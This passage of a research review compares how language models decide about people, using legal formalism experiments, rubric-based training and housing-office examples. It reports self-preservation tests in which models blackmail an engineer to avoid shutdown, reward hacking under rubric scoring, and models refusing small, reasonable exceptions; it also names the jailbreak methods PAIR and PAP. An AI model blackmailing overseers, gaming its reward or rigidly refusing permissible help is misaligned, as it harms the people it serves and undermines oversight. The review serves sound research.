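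Chan and colleagues trained small models on artificial data. These models followed the rule when they had learned the examples in training, but compared features when the examples were in the prompt. A language model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, was partly rule-based even with examples in the prompt, while one with a billion was hardly rule-based.

Hu and colleagues tested addition, which requires several steps, and found that models depended on neighbours in what they had learned from training. In Chan and colleagues' examples, a single feature was enough to predict the labels. This difference between the tasks may explain why the results differ, and neither finding necessarily holds for moral decisions. Following the simplest rule may also be poor judgement. The three housing decisions don't show that a hospital stay is irrelevant for someone without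 a child, so a careful caseworker would want to know why the office made them.

A moral version of the removal experiment could use the transfusion dilemma. Researchers would train two copies of a model, one on all the usual texts and the other on the same texts minus discussion of that dilemma and its close variants. Both would still learn from texts about consent and children's medical care. If the case were changed so that the parents consented, and only the first copy still recommended overriding a refusal, familiarity with the dilemma would be the likely cause. If the second copy also handled the original dilemma well, it would have reached the answer without learning it from that case.

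Chan and colleagues didn't test what their large language model had learned in training, because that would have meant controlling the training data and retraining at large scale. Finding every retelling of a famous dilemma would also be difficult. A smaller experiment would train an existing model further on invented dilemmas, repeating some much more often than others, and check whether altered versions of the most repeated dilemmas were the hardest for the model. When a developer keeps the training data secret, researchers can still use Fascendini and colleagues' method of asking the model to complete a familiar text. This shows which cases the model remembers, but not how it would decide if it hadn't seen them.

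### A matched-pair test

An office can test a model for stock answers without access to its training data. It needs pairs of cases that look alike but differ in one decisive fact, plus a version with only a trivial change. The transfusion dilemma shows how this works.

| Version | Change | What should happen to the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None: the parents refuse | Starting point |
| Trivial edit | It is raining instead of sunny | Stays the same |
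| Decisive edit | The parents have consented | Changes |

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) has ready-made instructions that tell a model to make the trivial edit by changing one morally irrelevant detail, such as the weather, and no more than a tenth of the text. A person should check the result, and people who haven't seen the model's answers should agree on the right verdict for every version.

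The score can be a simple difference:

Score = C − F

C is the share of decisive edits after which the model changes to the correct new verdict, and F is the share of trivial edits after which it changes its verdict at all. Both count only cases where the model got the original right. A model that responds correctly to 60% of the decisive edits but also changes its verdict after 10% of the trivial ones has a score (C − F) of 0.5. A model that always gives the stock answer scores 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit can't score above 0. The office should run each version several times.

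A low score on famous stories might mean only that the model doesn't understand the decisive fact. To rule this out, the experimenter can put the same fact into an unfamiliar story. For instance, an uncle who distrusts a drug company might refuse, or accept, an antidote for a poisoned child in his care. If the model scores 0.9 on unfamiliar stories and 0.5 on equally clear famous ones, the familiar surface details are probably causing the lower score.

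Some housing pairs should remove an excuse, as the late hospital stay does, and others should supply one, as the misdirected letters do. Otherwise, a model could do well just by being stricter whenever a file looked unusual. The office should also keep its pairs private, because a published twin can end up in training data and become a familiar case itself. For this reason, *Humanity's First Exam* makes public only 112 of its 544 prompts.

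## Whether models bend a rule for the person before them

A caseworker may find that a rule plainly applies and still think the result is wrong for the applicant. For example, a housing office may refuse everyone whose income is above a limit, including a family facing eviction that earns one dollar too much. Formalism means deciding by the applicable rule or precedent alone, whatever else is true of the person. To measure formalism in language models, researchers have given them the same cases as judges, law students and members of the public. The models usually kept to the rule more strictly than people did, though the wording of the question could make a big difference.

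### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal to an international war crimes tribunal. Spamann and Klöhn had already given the same case to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. A trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia by supporting the forces that committed them. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Some participants received a precedent saying that it did, which favoured overturning the conviction, and the rest received one saying that it did not. The officer was either a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. His attitude after the war has little to do with the legal question, so a formalist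 would ignore it.

The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. GPT-4o decided each version 25 times.

| Officer | Precedent favours | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Sympathetic | Overturning | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Unsympathetic | Overturning | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The students and GPT-4o responded to the precedent, while the judges did not but upheld the unsympathetic officer's conviction far more often than the sympathetic officer's. The judges and GPT-4o differed most in the first row, where the precedent counted against the sympathetic officer.

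In the judges' results, the effect of sympathy seems to depend strongly on the precedent, but the sample is small. Sympathy lowered the rate at which judges upheld the conviction by 60 percentage points when the precedent supported the conviction, and by 5 points when it did not. The 31 judges were split across four versions, with about eight for each, so a single vote can shift a rate by more than ten points. The judges also upheld the sympathetic officer's conviction more often when the precedent was on his side, which Posner and Saran call an anomaly and suspect is due to the small sample.

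GPT-4o was less of a formalist than the comparison with the judges suggests. When the precedent favoured overturning the conviction, the model still upheld it in about three-quarters of its runs. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so upholding the conviction was not a clear legal mistake. Posner and Saran suggest the model may lean towards upholding convictions because appeal courts usually do.

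Neither the judges nor the language model mentioned sympathy as a reason for the decision. The reason model of precedent relies on courts to state what decided a case, but these judges left out sympathy, which had apparently influenced them.

### Trying to make the model judge like a judge

Posner and Saran then changed the prompt to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they asked it to predict the votes of 25 federal judges, it predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold in every version of the case. When they told it to consider sympathy because real judges often do, sympathy did not affect its decisions, and precedent stopped affecting them. In one opinion, GPT-4o wrote that the officer's work for reconciliation might evoke some sympathy but did not reduce his guilt.

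They also gave GPT-4o a 1949 article by Lon Fuller, in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cave explorers who killed and ate a companion. The model predicted that two of these judges would uphold the sympathetic officer's conviction, two would overturn it and one would not decide. But when the model decided the appeal itself, using each judge's philosophy in turn, it upheld the conviction every time. Even when deciding as a legal realist, a judge who considers policy and morality alongside formal law, it used policy to explain why the precedent was right.

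Only one prompt produced a sympathy effect. When asked to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, GPT-4o was more likely to call the conviction correct if the officer was sympathetic. Posner and Saran treat this as bringing GPT-4o closer to the judges, but as they describe it, the effect is in the opposite direction, because the judges were more lenient to the sympathetic officer.

Posner and Saran reran the appeal on several models newer than GPT-4o. In twelve of the fourteen reruns, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. A judge who always followed the precedent would differ from the real judges by an average of 58 points across the four versions. Gemini 3 Pro differed by 58 or 60, depending on its settings, so it probably followed the precedent almost every time. Llama 4 Scout did respond to sympathy, as did GPT-4.1 at one of its two settings.

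Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the signs of remorse because it had to work from summaries, while some newer models could read everything. That explanation doesn't fit their description of the materials. They summarised only the trial judgment and the precedent, and gave GPT-4o the full agreed facts and briefs, which contained the details about the officer's remorse.

### A car accident and a cap on damages

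One objection to the war crimes case is that few judges ever see one like it. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, therefore used a more ordinary dispute, which Klerman and Spamann had put to 61 US federal judges. A passenger is severely injured in a car accident, and a court values her pain and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

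In Wyoming, a rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. In South Dakota, a looser standard selects the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both people lived at the time. They also made either the passenger or the driver more sympathetic, for instance by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

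GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 of its runs, while the judges followed it 52% of the time, or 61% in a regression that gives every version of the case equal weight. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic person. The judges applied the cap, which helps the driver, in 33% of cases when the driver was more sympathetic and 29% when the passenger was.

The judges' individual counts are more informative than the total:

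| Court | What the law required | Judges who followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | No cap | 7 of 8 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Cap | 3 of 5 |
| South Dakota (standard) | No cap | 16 of 25 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Cap | 6 of 23 |

Under the rule, 10 of 13 judges followed the law, compared with 22 of 48 under the standard. Judges followed the standard least often when it required them to cap the damages. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought the cap unjust and that the standard gave them a justification for avoiding it. This motive differs from sympathy for a party, because a judge may think that even an unpleasant victim deserves full compensation. Posner and Saran also doubt that every departure under the standard was an error, since it requires judges to consider several connections between the dispute and each state.

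Like GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it 92% of the time, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Scout 50%. GPT-4.1 also scored 50%, but it always followed the standard and never the rule, so it must have chosen the state where both people lived every time rather than guessing. None of the models favoured the sympathetic party.

Posner and Saran see a clear trend towards perfect formalism in newer models. The results of the two best performers support that view, but GPT-4o did better than the newer o4-mini. Developers have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro too, so these results don't show whether today's leading models are equally strict.

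### Law or justice

*Judge AI* and *Silicon Formalism* both cast the model as a judge, whose job is to apply the law. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) varied the instruction. In six experiments with short vignettes, they collected about 50,000 decisions and compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced law and justice. The models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice.

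Requiring reasons and supplying precedents affected people but had little effect on the models. *Law, Justice, and Reason-Giving* explains that having to write reasons is supposed to make judges deliberate more and follow the law more strictly. Models that already follow it closely have little room to become stricter. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less formalist, although Posner and Saran had found both prompts ineffective. Katz and Zamir's evidence is broader, since it comes from six experiments rather than one appeal. Even with these prompts, they found the three models, all now old, far more rigid than people.

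A defender of the models could reply that they followed the instruction and the people did not. A housing office that publishes an income limit may want it applied that strictly. But then, as with a scoring sheet, whoever writes the instruction decides how much a family's circumstances will count before anyone has read the file.

The rigidity also appears outside court cases. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave 303 people and thirteen models a policy and a case that broke it by a small or large amount. When a family was one dollar over the income limit for welfare benefits, 79.1% of people approved them. People were more lenient when the breach was smaller, but the models nearly always refused even small exceptions. Telling GPT-4o to reason about consequences barely helped. It refused to buy flour for a friend's birthday cake at one cent over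 the friend's limit, on the grounds that the friend might be upset. *AI and the Law*, a summary of Katz's research, reports that people sometimes share a loss with a contract partner in real hardship, but GPT-4o almost never did.

A rule's purpose, as well as its text, can affect whether models judge that someone has broken it. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked people and models about cases where the two could conflict. One rule bans dogs from a restaurant to prevent disturbance. A blind man's well-trained guide dog breaks the text but not the purpose, and a badly behaved pet monkey does the reverse. Both text and purpose affected the models' answers, much as they affected people's. This was also true of new stories written after the first models' training had ended, so those models were not just repeating published answers.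 The later experiments included newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5.

One difference is that Nunes and colleagues asked for an opinion about whether someone had broken a rule, while DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues asked for a decision under a policy. A model might recognise that being one dollar over an income limit hardly matters to the limit's purpose and still refuse the family. An experimenter could check this by asking the same model both questions about the same family.

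### Ratings of victims and prestigious defendants

In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) found that irrelevant personal details changed models' answers considerably. Liu tested five models for the virtuous-victim effect, people's tendency to see someone as a better person because they have suffered a wrong. In one story, a student called Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. Lucia does the same thing in both versions, but the models rated her trustworthiness and moral character higher when the classmate broke it.

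On a nine-point scale, the increase ranged from 0.5 points for DeepSeek V3.1 to 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.5 for people in the earlier research Liu used as a benchmark. In a second story, about sexual assault, two models gave the woman the maximum score of 9 in the version without an assault, so their scores could not rise. People in the earlier research rated a victim lower if she had first consented to intimacy and then wanted to stop, but no model that rated both kinds of victim did this.

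Liu also looked for halo effects, in which prestige affects an unrelated judgement. In a discrimination case with the same facts, the models awarded employees about 1.6 to 3 times as much when the employer was a prestigious company, compared with 3 times in the human benchmark. An expert witness's university affected the models much less than it affected people, by 0.1 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale compared with 1.5. A defendant's occupation had mixed effects on the sentence. Liu collected only about ten valid answers per version from each model, and they varied widely, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and two versions of GPT-5, are no longer current.

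### Whether the question decides which facts count

These results don't directly contradict the evidence of formalism. Lucia's score rates her character, and no rule requires the model to ignore what happened to her. The tribunal's legal question did not involve the officer's character. A model could therefore rate a victim's character more highly and still apply a rule against her, as a strict judge might.

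Katz and Zamir provide the best evidence that the instruction determines which considerations count, because the decisions changed when they changed the instruction. But the instruction doesn't explain every result. GPT-4o showed no sympathy effect in the war crimes appeal even when the prompt told it to consider sympathy, and the employer's prestige affected the award in the discrimination case even though that was a legal case. Perhaps irrelevant facts have more influence when the answer is an amount or a rating than when a rule leads to one of two verdicts. *Silicon Formalism* offers some support for this, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick followed the law more often under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's looser standard.

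Recommendations also vary by model. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* gave several models the same facts and asked whether to break a contract. Without a lawyer's role in the prompt, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Every model correctly calculated the price above which breaking the contract would be profitable, but they differed in how heavily they relied on that calculation.

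An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving one model the war crimes appeal and asking, in separate runs, whether to uphold the conviction, how long the sentence should be, and how good a person the officer is. If remorse affected only the character rating, then which facts count would depend on the question asked. If it also affected the sentence, then remorse would be influencing a legal decision because the model had discretion. That influence may be appropriate, since many people think remorse is a proper reason for a lighter sentence.

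### Error or wisdom

If a model follows the law more closely than federal judges do, the judges may be making mistakes that it avoids. Spamann and Klöhn gave their judges an hour for the war crimes appeal, and about one judge in ten wrote reasons that contradicted the recorded vote, which the researchers then corrected. GPT-4o made no such mistakes. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* found that the sentences 123 retired judges gave in two fictional cases varied much more than those from GPT, Gemini and Claude. Judges who give very different sentences on identical facts are probably not all exercising wisdom.

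The judges may instead have seen injustices that the rule did not allow for. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps like the one in the car accident case, and Kansas's did so in 2019, after the experiment. On this reading, the judges who avoided the cap did what judges often do when a law produces an unfair result. But the Kansas decision offers only limited support, because the court relied on the right to a jury trial and not on the unfairness of undercompensating victims.

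Posner leans towards the second reading because GPT-4o resembled the students. He asked in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Most people would not, but students who lack the experience to run a trial or assess a witness may still be better at applying a precedent they have just read. The judges' greater experience also can't explain why they were harder on the sympathetic officer when the precedent favoured him.

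The judges' written opinions in the car accident case offer some evidence of error rather than rule-bending. Of the 26 judges who departed from the expected answer under the South Dakota standard, 14 went by where the two people lived by the time of the trial, although the law goes by where they lived at the time of the accident. But nine of these mistakes avoided the cap and only five imposed it, even though slightly more judges had cases in which the mistake would impose it. The difference could easily be chance, or a dislike of the cap may have made some judges less careful about the date. None of the 17 judges who wrongly avoided the cap mentioned it in their opinions, while 7 of the 21 GPT-4o opinions that wrongly avoided it did.

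Researchers could test this directly by showing those judges the correct date and letting them decide again. Judges who had made a mistake should change their decision, while those who objected to the cap should keep it and could explain why. Researchers could also repeat the war crimes appeal and vary the officer's remorse and nationality separately. In the original, the sympathetic officer was always a Croat and the unsympathetic one always a Serb, so the apparent compassion for a remorseful man could partly be prejudice about nationality.

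Outcomes can help when the purpose of a decision is clear. Posner and Saran describe a study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court. A statistical model predicted this better than the judges, and using it could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. Formalists can take this as proof that the judges should have followed the statute. But some judges also considered the seriousness of the charge and public safety, which the statute left out, and a realist could say they were right to. Better predictions can't settle that disagreement, because it is about what bail decisions are for.

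## What training pushes a model towards each way of deciding

No published study seems to have compared otherwise identical models trained to make decisions about people, some from features and others from cases. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from experiments in which researchers trained models to choose between apartments, give medical advice, refuse dangerous requests or resist temptations to misbehave.

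### Learning a scoring sheet from examples

Caputo compares a model's training data to legal precedent, since in both the past guides later decisions. But training a model on decided cases can teach it a set of weights just as well as it can teach it to reason from cases. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary people. Each person always chose between two things of the same kind, such as apartments for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor, which differed on the same five attributes every time. The researchers gave each person five random weights between −100 and 100, and the person chose whichever option had the higher weighted sum. The training data included 50 choices per person but not the weights.

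The models then chose between new pairs of options on each person's behalf. The weights implied by their choices correlated with the true weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini. A housing office that trained a model on decisions made with its scoring sheet would therefore probably teach it the sheet, even though the training data contained only cases. A careful caseworker's decisions would also include exceptions. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would learn those, because the imaginary people never made exceptions.

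Plunkett and colleagues also asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The answers correlated at about .5 with the weights implied by the models' choices. Training the models on correct reports for half of the imaginary people raised the correlation for the other half to about .75. This suggests that training can make a model's account of its own decisions more accurate, at least when the decisions rest on fixed weights. A report of weights would explain little about a decision that depended on the date of a hospital stay.

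### Judgement and rules in Claude's constitution

Developers also write down how they want a model to behave and train it towards that description. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published its current description, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) distinguish guiding a model with clear rules and decision procedures from cultivating good judgement and values that it can apply in context. They generally prefer cultivating judgement and try to explain the rules they keep.

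One reason Askell and colleagues give for relying on Claude's judgement is that it is highly capable. People trust experienced professionals to use their judgement instead of following "rigid checklists", and Anthropic wants to treat Claude in a similar way. The other reason is that they think teaching a model even a narrow behaviour can change its broader picture of what it is. A model taught always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person, might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the people it talks to. By the same logic, a model trained to refuse every family one dollar over an income limit might learn to put protecting the office first in other decisions too. This hypothesis is plausible, but the constitution presents it as Anthropic's current understanding and gives no data for it.

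Askell and colleagues acknowledge in the constitution that rules are more transparent and predictable than judgement, make violations easier to identify, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. They think rules make most sense when errors would do serious harm, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. All three conditions could hold in a housing office. A wrong refusal can leave someone without a home, models have ranked the same households differently from run to run, and applicants could gain by learning which excuses work. Someone could therefore accept the constitution's general preference for judgement and still want rules for housing grants.

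Most of the constitution describes factors and priorities for Claude to weigh in reaching a holistic judgement. Such judgement need not be case-based, because a model could either consider afresh what each factor means for each person or give the factors much the same weights every time.

### The Model Spec and its worked examples

OpenAI has a comparable document called the Model Spec. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it has a fairly small set of hard rules that users can't override and a larger set of defaults that they can. It also includes lists of considerations and worked examples for grey areas. In one example, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer starts on the plan, while the bad one first asks the user to consider the ethics of the business. These examples resemble precedents more than paradigm cases, because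 they usually concern hard requests near the boundary between two decisions.

OpenAI argues that intelligence can't replace explicit guidance, because intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make between values. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have nothing specific to debate, and the model would decide where every boundary lies. A scoring sheet similarly gives a refused applicant something specific to dispute. A model also rarely knows a user's full situation, and specific guidance makes its answers to similar requests more alike. But OpenAI doesn't expect rules to cover everything. It compares the Model Spec to a constitution that also needs case law, and expects skills such as reasoning well about human values in context to matter more as models become more autonomous.

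Anthropic keeps some firm rules and OpenAI leaves room for judgement, so the two companies differ less than they would if one relied only on judgement and the other only on rules. Anthropic addresses its document mainly to Claude, while OpenAI addresses the Model Spec mainly to people. Both companies say that their models don't always behave as the documents describe, so neither document is evidence of how a model would treat an applicant.

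### When a principle has several readings

A written principle may not settle which way of deciding a model learns. "Treat applicants fairly" could mean taking 3 points from everyone who missed appointments, or making allowances for people who were in hospital. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured how often such differences arise. They adapted 56 rules from an earlier version of Claude's constitution and had five models judge whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, the models' judgments were split in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about equality, fair treatment and protection from discrimination, they were split in more than 85%.

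These figures count a single dissenter as disagreement, so the researchers also used a measure that reflects how evenly the judges split, called entropy:

H = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

P(y) is the share of judges who reach verdict y. With five judges and natural logarithms, the entropy H is 0 if all agree, 0.50 if one dissents and 0.67 if two do. For the five rules that caused the most disagreement, the researchers told every judge to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading the rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. They tried twelve methods borrowed from law. A shared method usually lowered disagreement, though some methods hardly helped with some rules.

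Differences in interpretation can affect training because models often judge the answers used in it. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using randomly chosen principles. A model then picks the better of two answers, and its choices become the reward for further training. If it interprets fairness as identical deductions for everyone, it will reward answers that apply identical deductions. A shared method of interpretation makes the reward more consistent, but all the judges could still share a bad interpretation.

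### Training on rules with cases added

Caputo would clarify vague principles by adding decided cases that show what they mean. Chen and Zhang's Case Law Grounding gave a model cases while it was deciding, but a study of dangerous requests comes closer to testing cases as training material. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, started from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason from written specifications. In the study's version, a model received a request together with the relevant safety rules, reasoned about the rules and then answered. GPT-4o filtered out poor reasoning and answers. The researchers then trained the model on the remaining examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it would learn to reason from the rules without being shown them.

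They trained some copies of two small models this way, using detailed rules. They trained other copies on reasoning about the same requests, but with short, simple rules and illustrative cases. The table shows how harmful the models' answers were, with higher scores meaning more harm. PAIR and PAP are techniques for tricking a model into complying.

| Model and type of request | Detailed rules | Short rules with cases |
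|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, plain request | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, PAIR | 33.9 | 27.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, PAP | 13.6 | 10.6 |
| Deepthought-8B, plain request | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Deepthought-8B, PAIR | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| Deepthought-8B, PAP | 28.9 | 24.6 |

The copies trained with cases were also more helpful with harmless requests. Jin and colleagues think detailed rules encourage a model to match words in the request to words in the rules. In their example, an instructor wants students to attack a simple website that the instructor hosts for a class. A model that follows a rule against helping with cyberattacks would probably refuse, although the target is harmless.

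The second set of copies, which had cases, did better in every row, but it also had much shorter rules. The comparison didn't include a version with short rules and no cases, so some or all of the improvement could come from removing detail from the rules. Getting better at spotting dangerous requests also doesn't necessarily make a model better at deciding whether an applicant's excuse is valid.

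### Training on reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared training on examples of good behaviour with and without an explanation. Their tests gave a model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. After the researchers trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI didn't misbehave, the rate fell only to 15%.

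To get better examples, the researchers added an instruction when generating the answers, such as to think carefully about an AI's role and be open about uncertainty, then removed it before training. The AI in these examples was more likely to discuss its ethical obligations. Training on these examples lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

In a very different set of examples, Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma and might be able to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Training on only 3 million tokens of this advice matched the result from the 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of misconduct. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. Claude rewrote each one to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and without this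 step the rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than only showing the action. Their evidence is good, but the added instruction that prompted the AI to give reasons also told it to oppose deception, follow established rules and leave final decisions to people. The improvement could partly come from those values. A cleaner test would keep the values and decisions the same and remove only the explanations.

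They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely.

These tests all measure the model's own misconduct or values. A model that would never blackmail an engineer might still take 3 points from every applicant who missed appointments. The advice data also isn't evidence for training on cases over principles, because each example combines a particular dilemma with an answer rewritten to fit a general document. But it does suggest that an office training a model on old files should include good explanations of the decisions.

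### Text that asserts and text that describes

The wording of training text can also matter. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, wrote pairs of short passages about animals that differed in one feature of style. For example, one passage says there is a moral duty to free animals trapped in ventilation shafts, and its partner says there is a protocol for doing so. They trained copies of Llama 3.2 1B on either 100 passages with a feature or 100 without it, then measured how strongly each copy preferred an answer that favoured animal welfare over one that acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion.

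| Feature of the training text | Effect on Llama 3.2 1B | Effect on Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

A copy's preference is the average log-probability per token that it gives to the welfare answer, minus the same figure for the other answer. Each effect in the table is the average preference of copies trained on passages with the feature, minus that of copies trained on passages without it. The effect of certainty on Mistral could easily be due to chance. Brazilek and Dunn summarise the pattern by saying that models learn a position from text that asserts it, but learn only the scene from text that describes one. This slightly oversimplifies the results, since telling events as a story also strengthened the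 preference. Both models preferred the welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions before training, and most passages weakened that preference in Llama. Some positive effects therefore mean only that passages with the feature weakened the preference less than passages without it.

This is weak evidence that a housing office file full of concrete detail may teach a model little about the right decision unless someone also states the decision and the reason for it. But the experiment measured how far text moves a model towards one conclusion, and a good caseworker has to reach different conclusions about similar files. Confident moral language might make a model more sympathetic to every applicant without making it better at checking dates.

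### How a rubric becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer. In mathematics, software can check the result, but advice about a patient or a moral dilemma has no answer key. Developers therefore often use a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure. Each prompt comes with its own criteria, and each criterion has a weight. The model in training writes several answers, and a second model, the judge, decides whether each answer meets each criterion. When all the criteria describe things a good answer should do, the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

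R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each w is a weight, and each g is 1 if the answer meets its criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average.

Suppose a housing office trains a model on the file of an applicant whose hospital stay began a week after the last missed appointment. Of two possible answers, one is brief and correct, while the other addresses more points but wrongly excuses the missed appointments.

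| Criterion | Weight | Brief, correct answer | Long, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes from the dates that the stay is no excuse | 4 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the missed appointments | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions the hospital stay | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions the child | 2 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to appeal | 2 | No | Yes |

Both answers earn 8 of the 12 points, so training would reward them equally. The long answer is easier to learn, because a model can mention a child or an appeal without understanding the dates.

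Real rubrics mostly reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that this type carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% depended on the judge checking that a statement was true or that something was absent. In a set of rubrics written by physicians, the split was less extreme, at 76.1% and 22.5%. The imbalance is understandable, because listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing every way an answer can go wrong.

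### Higher scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with a fairly accurate judge, then had three leading models compare its answers with the original model's. When given the rubric, the three models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they chose the original model's answers on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

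The problem was worse with a weaker judge. In medicine, the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Often the judge had given credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion. In a housing office, such a judge might credit an answer for comparing the dates when it had only mentioned them.

Mahmoud and colleagues say their analysis of the imbalance is correlational, so it doesn't establish that the emphasis on including things caused the decline. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) goes further by keeping the criteria the same and changing how they are combined. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on criteria like those used in training, while appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians,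 such as whether the answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria scored separately and added | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Criteria in groups, each of which must be met in full | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| All criteria scored together | 34.9 | 36.7 |

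Training a model on the sum of separate scores raised coverage but cut appropriateness by 28.1 points. When the judge instead read the whole list and gave one overall score, the model avoided 10.7 points of that loss, or nearly 40%. Shorter answers made little difference, so length alone doesn't explain the result. When told only that a baby had a fever, a model trained on summed scores wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

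The researchers could see the problem before any training by editing the untrained model's answers and recalculating the reward. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Grouping the criteria removed the gain from naming items. If the office in the housing example put the first three criteria in one group and the last two in another, the brief answer would still earn 8 points, but the long one would earn only 4.

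Two language-model judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%. Both preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, and they disagreed about science. Even with the best way of combining the medical criteria, the trained model scored far below the untrained model on appropriateness. These results don't measure what happened to patients.

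### Whether rubrics teach checklist reasoning about people

The medical results give some support to the idea that rubric training teaches models to judge people by adding up features. The task required understanding a patient's situation, but the trained model learned to mention many relevant things while burying or missing the decision that mattered. If a model writes its reasoning before deciding about an applicant, a habit of going through a list could also affect the decision.

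Developers can also apply rubrics directly to moral reasoning. *MoReBench* (2025) provides more than 23,000 criteria for 1,000 moral scenarios and scores the reasoning rather than the verdict. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, trained models using a weighted sum of these criteria as the reward. The best training method raised one model's average score on real-world dilemmas from 0.37 to 0.67. High-scoring answers to moral questions were also more alike than high-scoring answers to mathematics problems, which could mean the rubrics favour one style of moral reasoning. The scores come from the same kind of rubric as the reward, so they can't show whether the reasoning improved in other ways.

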